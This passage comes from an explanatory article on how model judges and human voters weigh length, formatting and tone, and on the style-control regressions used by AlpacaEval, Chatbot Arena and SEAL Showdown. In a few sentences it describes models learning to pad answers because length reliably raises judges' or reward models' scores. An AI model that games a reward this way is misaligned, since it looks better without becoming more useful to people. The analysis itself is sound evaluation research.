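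On the replies to academics, five of the eight judges agreed with people on between 84.4% and 84.6% of pairs, although their alignments ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. Such similar agreement rates are surprising for models as different as Gemini 1.5 and Mixtral, and a flaw in the test may be the cause. These judges are therefore weak evidence that a model can often agree with people's choices without sharing their priorities.

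Factor-level alignment is therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect more closely than as a second measure of quality. If Mixtral really favours off-topic facts, a developer can read some of the pairs to find out why. The difference between 0.24 and 0.51 doesn't by itself show that Tulu would be the better judge.

### Attempts to bring models closer to people

If models judge better than they write, their judgements might improve their writing. Oh and colleagues first tried this by retraining a Tulu model. The model wrote summaries with target scores from 1 to 5, compared them in pairs, and re-ranked them by how often it had chosen each one. The researchers then trained it on 4,000 examples with the corrected scores and tested it on 500 new ones.

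The model's alignment with people when writing rose from 0.111 to 0.156. Oh and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but only one more pair of factors was in the same order as people's, 26 instead of 25. Alignment fell to −0.111, or 20 pairs, in a version trained on summaries that people had preferred. That drop is larger, but still less than one standard deviation of the scores that random rankings would produce. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's own judgements are better training material than human ones.

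Their other experiment gave the writing models feedback without retraining them. A model wrote two summaries of a post, GPT-4o picked the better one and explained its choice, and the first model used the explanation to write an improved summary. For comparison, models also improved summaries without feedback, either by combining the two or by revising each separately. Oh and colleagues measured which factors increased between the first summaries and the improved ones, and correlated the resulting ranking with people's priorities.

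| Writer | Combined two summaries, no feedback | Revised each summary, no feedback | Used GPT-4o's feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.29 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| Tulu 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.24 | 0.16 |

The improvement appears with all three writers, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the retraining experiment. But the feedback prompt also included a sentence, missing from the other prompts, saying that a summary should accomplish the same purpose as the post and convey the same key information. Matching the post's intent was people's top priority, so that sentence alone could have produced some of the gain. A fairer test would have included it in all three prompts. The measure also doesn't show whether people would have preferred the new summaries.

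GPT-4o's explanations only partly describe the properties associated with its choices. In the 30 that one of the researchers read, intent came up 20 times, coverage 15 times and length 10 times. Formality never came up, even though it had the highest score of any property when GPT-4o was the judge.

In the preprint, Oh and colleagues also tried to correct judges more directly. For each of two judges, they found a factor that the judge ranked higher than people did and added advice about it to the prompt. They told the Tulu judge, for example, that coherence was not the primary factor in a good summary. Its agreement with people on 200 pairs rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, compared with 53.2% when the advice concerned a randomly chosen factor. Mixtral's agreement rose only from 65.1% to 66.4%, a gain of two or three pairs.

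Mixtral's starting point of 65.1% is also well above its 52.6% on the main set of summaries. The 200 pairs may have been easier, or the researchers may have treated ties differently. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how much such advice would help on other pairs.

The preprint also compares reward models with the Tulu models trained on them. The reward models' priorities were closer to people's than the Tulu models' were, both when the Tulu models wrote answers and when they judged them. The larger reward model came closer than the smaller one. Oh and colleagues infer that the mismatch doesn't originate in the reward models. It could arise when a language model is trained to produce high-scoring answers and learns to add length because that reliably raises the score. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

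### What models value in chatbot answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared people's choices in Chatbot Arena conversations with those of 32 language models, using regressions on 29 properties instead of concordance scores. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own stance and clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Stronger models such as GPT-4 Turbo put more weight on correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

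This seems to contradict the idea that models give style more weight than people do, but GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the errors. Its choices may therefore match those labels more closely than people's choices do, even if it gives accuracy no more weight. People may also have missed errors that they would have penalized had they noticed them.

Models of similar size tended to have similar preferences, regardless of how developers had trained them. Fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant changed its preferences little, which suggests that many of those preferences come from its earlier training to predict ordinary text. This result is from early 2024, when such fine-tuning was less extensive than it is now.

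Li, Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a developer could use a judge's preferences to raise a model's score. They made models' answers show more of the properties the judge favoured, sometimes by training the models further and sometimes without more training. This raised scores, and adding the properties the judge liked least lowered them. Scores changed by up to 0.59 points on MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, and by up to 31.94 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is scored from 0 to 100.

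This evidence comes from changing the answers, so it is stronger evidence of influence than a regression coefficient. It doesn't isolate each property, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Either way, a model can gain many benchmark points by learning to produce what the judge rewards, without necessarily becoming more useful to people.

### Do judges follow their own criteria?

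Developers often give a model judge a list of criteria and expect its overall verdict to reflect them. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that do well with such judges also do well on more concrete tests. They built SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They found that judges' preferences did not correlate with any of the three, and that judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

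This finding is about how judges differ from concrete tests, not how they differ from people. A person who can't check a fact may also choose the better-presented answer, so a judge that rewards style over accuracy could imitate human voters fairly well and still be a poor guide to accuracy.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), a later paper with the same first author, compares judges' overall verdicts with their ratings on each criterion. It uses Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers to difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. If a judge rates one answer higher for correctness, completeness and style, it should usually prefer that answer overall. For one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the separate ratings explained less than 10% of the variation in the overall verdicts.

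Some of that variation may be random, and some may come from properties missing from the list. Either way, an analyst couldn't reconstruct this judge's verdicts from its ratings, and a developer who reworded the criteria couldn't be confident that the verdicts would change.

For most criteria, correlations between the ratings also exceeded 0.93, so one rating shared at least 86% of its variation with another. A judge's ratings may all reflect one general assessment of the answer. If so, five ratings provide little more information than one, and a regression can't reliably estimate how much each contributes to the verdict.

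### Evidence from newer models

PROFILE's models are at least two years old, and more recent studies are narrower. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares human and model judges on 18 features discovered by a sparse autoencoder, with length and the other features held constant. When an answer fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, the associated change in win rate was about four percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people, so Claude was somewhat more favourable to refusals. The other models were closer to people on this feature. The model judges also differed significantly from people on several other features, so the disagreements aren't confined to length and layout.

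Models can agree with people much less on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Style over Substance: LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on conversations among several characters. The judges' agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.11 to 0.17. If chance agreement were 50%, they would match the human verdict about 56% to 58% of the time. These multi-character conversations have distinct personalities, complicated turn-taking and no single goal, so a judge can't easily apply the standards it would use for a helpful answer.

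*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) examines preferences about code, on which experts themselves disagree. People rated how strongly they preferred one piece of code to another, and two people's ratings of the same pair differed by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 points on average. The paper reports that a model can learn the overall distribution of people's preferences without learning what drives their decisions in particular cases. For example, if people prefer the first program in half of the pairs, a model that chooses at random will also prefer the first program about half the time, but it will agree with people on only about half of the pairs.

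A model can also match the typical human rating by accident because it consistently leans in one direction. The paper's measure of disagreement makes this easy to miss, since it is the average difference between two people's ratings of the same pair, but for a model it is the distance from the human average. If two programmers rate a pair 2 and 6, they disagree by 4 points, while a model that answers 4 has a disagreement of zero, although neither programmer chose that rating.

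These three studies show that recent models still differ from people on some properties and in some kinds of text. None of them compares how a model writes with how it judges, so they can't show whether today's models still lengthen their writing to improve it.

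## What happens to model rankings when style is held constant?

If judges tend to choose long, heavily formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by changing how the model presents its answers. In 2024, the groups behind two widely used rankings tried to remove this advantage by adding style factors to their regressions and comparing the models as if all their answers had the same style.

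### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference in the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, however, models could exploit the judge's preference further than they probably could have exploited people's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

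log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ

The model term, θ, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the evaluated answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the weight on length. Because tanh levels off, the length term is 0.76φ when the evaluated answer is one standard deviation longer, 0.96φ when it is two standard deviations longer, and barely increases beyond that.

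The instruction term accounts for some instructions suiting the baseline better than others. In this term, γ measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that matters for the evaluated model. Dubois and colleagues estimated γ once, from all the models together, and then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

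The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all 805 instructions, with d set to zero to remove the length term. Suppose a model has θ = −0.3 and φ = 0.8, and its answer to an average instruction (γ = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its log-odds of winning are −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.31, which is a 58% chance. Without the length term, its log-odds are −0.3, a 43% chance, so the model is no longer expected to beat the baseline.

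The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a 43% win rate into 57%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not guarantee either property.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2% by adding a small penalty for large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models.

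### Brevity, detail and agreement with people

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could change the scores by prompting the same models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Standard, raw | Detailed, raw | Concise, controlled | Standard, controlled | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
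| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked for brevity. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo led by more than 11 points. The standard deviation across the three prompts fell from about 25% of the average score to 10%.

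That summary figure somewhat overstates the correction's effect, because most models' controlled scores are higher, so the same spread is a smaller share of the average. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, but Claude 2.1's shrank only from 15 to 12. In log-odds, which are better suited to comparing low win rates, Claude's range fell from 1.16 to 0.67. The regression may have missed part of the effect of length, or Claude's detailed answers may really have been better.

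The correction also made AlpacaEval's ranking more like Chatbot Arena's. Over the 38 models in both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model's position in the two rankings typically differed by about four places before the correction and about two after it. The improvement could still be partly luck, since a test for a difference between the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07.

Chatbot Arena's ranking was not corrected for length then, so the comparison can't show that people are indifferent to length. More likely, the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than Arena's voters did, so removing the effect of length entirely brought the results closer to the voters' choices than leaving it in. Removing only part of the effect might have brought them closer still. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also respond to surface features.

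The largest losses were among open models that developers had trained on preferences. One version of Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters against the baseline's 2,049, fell eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. This fits the suspicion that some developers had been improving their scores with longer answers, but it would also happen if their models were wordy for other reasons.

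### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction in August 2024. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains that the correction adds four variables to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length in tokens and in the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements.

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

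Each z is a style difference and each w is its coefficient. The computer estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients together, but the leaderboard uses only the strengths. Because every model has its own strength, the length coefficient depends on how votes change when the same two models differ in length by more or less than usual, and not simply on how wordy models compare with terse ones.

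LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 20/1,020, or 0.02, between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 20/60, or 0.33, between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the ratios so that the coefficients of different factors can be compared.

| Factors in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
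| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more headers wins only 50.6% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

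An advantage of 0.249 in log-odds is worth about 43 points on the Elo scale, which is a lot near the top of the leaderboard. In a sample ranking of 2025 models without style control in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, only 63 points separated first place from tenth.

Five models shared sixth place before the correction, because the leaderboard gives models the same rank when it can't clearly separate them. The table shows where each of the five ranked afterward.

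| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

With style held constant, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Grok-2 fell from second to fifth. ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th. LMSYS also reports a substantial rise for Llama 3.1 405B, but the model stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

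Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. According to these results, presentation was part of the reason, although the regression can't show whether voters were wrong to care about it.

### Tone and emoji

Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional than earlier ones and wanted to know whether this helped their rankings. A program counted the emoji, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each model's side of the conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

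| Factor | All factors | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length is still the most important factor. The coefficient for emoji is close to zero, so there is little sign that emoji win votes once tone and formatting are held fixed. Controlling for length and formatting shrinks the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third, probably because enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

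Every answer has exactly one tone, so the regression can only compare tones with each other. The signs of the tone coefficients therefore don't show whether voters like warmth or dislike coldness, since either preference would produce the same votes.

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more neutral style, rose.

### Why the raw results by tone look much larger

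Chen and colleagues also counted how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. A 78% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.28, but the coefficients for very positive and negative tone differ by only 0.07, which would give a win rate of 52%.

Some of this discrepancy may come from the units. If Chen and colleagues rescaled the tone labels as LMSYS had rescaled the other factors, each coefficient corresponds to a change of one standard deviation, and for a rare tone, going from absent to present is a change of several standard deviations. For example, if 2% of answers are negative, 15% are very positive, and the tones of the two answers in a pair are unrelated, that change is about five standard deviations for a negative tone and two for a very positive one. The predicted win rate would then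 rise to 57%, still far below 78%.

The rest of the gap has to come from other differences between the answers, since raw win rates reflect every difference between a very positive answer and a negative one. The positive answer may be longer or come from a stronger model. The negative one may be a curt refusal, and Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals. The regression attributes those votes to length and model strength where it can, and attributes only the rest to tone.

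Oddly, very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time in the raw results. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer one that does it enthusiastically. If so, tone would be part of following the instruction, but a single coefficient for each tone would treat it as style separate from the task.

### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes in an ordinary chat application, which occasionally shows users a second, anonymous answer beside the one from the model they are using. Raw win rates again suggest a strong effect of length. The answer on the left won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

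The ranking controls for length, Markdown, loading time and which model the user was already talking to. Loading time matters because the two answers appear at the same time, so users can see which model is slower. Slower answers tended to win. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the result. For example, a model may take longer when it works the problem out more thoroughly.

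The table shows the ranks of six models under each control.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

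The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI held length constant. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh when only loading time was held constant. If the extra thinking improves its answers, controlling for loading time may remove some of that benefit along with the effect of the wait on raters' impressions.

OpenAI's o3 shows a simpler reason to control for formatting. It ranked ninth partly because its API didn't consistently format answers in Markdown, which a line in the prompt might have fixed, and Scale AI displayed the answers as they came. Holding Markdown constant raised o3 to fifth, but adding controls for length and loading time returned it to ninth.

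### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

The April 2025 dispute over Llama 4 Maverick made style a question of fair competition. The model Meta had entered in the Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the public version to the site and changed their rules.

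The experimental model's rank fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, which suggests that its presentation had helped it. But voters continued to like it. It was still ninth without style control in LMArena's sample ranking, which uses votes from after the dispute. Style control couldn't have settled the complaint, because even if people had voted for the experimental model only for its accuracy, its rank would have been little evidence of the quality of the different model that people could download.

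A developer can also move up the rankings without changing a model's style. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique published later that month, objected to private testing and selective reporting. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with 1,000 votes. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring version will appear about 17 points better than it is. A regression on length and formatting doesn't correct this error, but scoring that version again on new votes does.

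Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several versions of a model before a release. Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model became public. A company that offers early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it differs.

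### What Arena controls for now

Arena's main text leaderboard now appears to use style control by default. LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks benchmark results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. In August 2025, Arena also announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, because style affects votes on search answers differently. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if the ordinary ranking were the default elsewhere. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

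Arena probably still controls for the original four style factors. Its *FAQ* mentions style control without listing the factors. Chen and colleagues said in April 2025 that they would soon extend the control for tone to every category. But the data released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* that July included only token and Markdown counts for style control. Arena says it has logged every change to its methods since that month, and the log up to late October 2026 has no entry adding tone or emoji.

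Arena added two other corrections in May 2026. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and it found that voters in these comparisons tended to favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. The regressions for text, vision, search and documents now include a term for each effect. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because position has nothing to do with the answer, whereas length is part of the answer that the voter is judging.

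### Should a ranking remove style?

Supporters of the correction argue that style isn't ability, because a user can change the length or layout of a model's answers with one sentence in the prompt but can't add to its knowledge of chemistry that way. Dubois and colleagues say that people usually think of a benchmark as a test of the model, not of the model together with its prompt, so a ranking shouldn't depend heavily on whether the prompt asks for more detail. Developers also have good reason to exploit whatever voters reward. Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment are now being judged partly by these scores.

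The argument about gaming is persuasive, but style control removes the reward only for the factors in the regression. A developer who can no longer gain from length may turn to confidence, flattery or charm. Chen and colleagues wrote about increasingly expressive models eight months after LMSYS began to control for length and formatting. The models may have changed for other reasons, but their tone could still win them votes in a ranking that corrected only for length and formatting.

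Opponents of style control can reply that presentation is part of what users want. Numbered steps help someone who asks for installation instructions, and using them when they help is a useful skill for a model. Readers who receive answers as the model writes them have little use for a ranking adjusted for style. LMSYS partly agrees, saying that human preference depends on how something is said as well as what is said.

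A more serious objection to correcting for length is that longer answers often contain more information. Hu and colleagues found that detailed answers beat ordinary ones, while repeated text didn't help. If their explanation is right, correcting for length also removes credit for information. LMSYS treats length as a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as an unwanted mediator between the model and the verdict. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

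A hypothetical example shows how each correction treats useful length. Two models write answers that are one unit longer than an opponent's but otherwise equally good. The first model uses the extra length for helpful facts, which add 0.4 to its log-odds, and the second uses it for padding, which adds 0.1. Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, which here would be about 0.25. AlpacaEval estimates one for each model, so it would find 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The example ignores tanh and the penalty on φ for simplicity.

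| Chance of beating the opponent | No control | One coefficient for all models | A coefficient for each model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model that adds facts | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Model that adds padding | 52% | 46% | 50% |

AlpacaEval's method removes the whole benefit of length, whether it came from facts or padding, and rates both models equal to their opponent. Arena's method removes the average benefit, so the informative model keeps some of its lead and the padded one falls behind an opponent that voters liked slightly less. Under Arena's method, cutting the padding could raise the padded model's rank, while cutting facts would hurt the informative model. These incentives are sensible, but they depend on the average. If nearly all extra length on the site were padding, the coefficient would be close to 0.1 and the correction would hardly affect either model.

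Both methods also need each model's answers to vary in length relative to its opponents'. If a model's answers were always one unit longer than its opponents', a regression on that model's votes alone couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's strength. Arena could still apply the coefficient learned from other models, but that coefficient might not suit this one.

LMSYS calls its analysis observational, as do Chen and colleagues, who warn that a positive tone may be correlated with quality. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. Such a trial could show how much voters' choices change when a model is told to write more, but if the longer answers also contained more facts, someone would still have to decide whether to count those facts.

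The style coefficients look fairly dependable as descriptions of the votes. The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, when the regression included more factors. LMArena reported in July 2025 that the style coefficients had been fairly stable. A stable coefficient can still overstate the effect of length if longer answers have consistently been more informative.

### Which question does each ranking answer?

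An ordinary ranking estimates which models' answers Arena's visitors choose when the answers are shown as the models wrote them. That makes it a better guide than a style-controlled ranking for someone who wants to use a chatbot with its default settings and whose tastes and questions are like the average visitor's. Attempts at personal rankings suggest that some people's tastes and questions differ from the average.

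The style-controlled ranking estimates which models those visitors would choose if all the answers had the same length and the same amount of Markdown. It is more useful to a company that will set the length and layout itself, such as in an app that shows short, plain messages. But it is still only a prediction, and a model that writes excellent long answers may do much worse when it has to be brief. In AlpacaEval, asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers lowered even its length-controlled score from 50.0% to 41.9%. The company would learn more by giving the leading models its own instructions and comparing the short answers they produce.

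Neither the original ranking nor the style-controlled one measures accuracy, which requires a test with known correct answers. When length and formatting are held constant, tone, confidence and agreement with the user can still influence votes, and voters who miss a wrong date in a long answer may also miss it in a short one.
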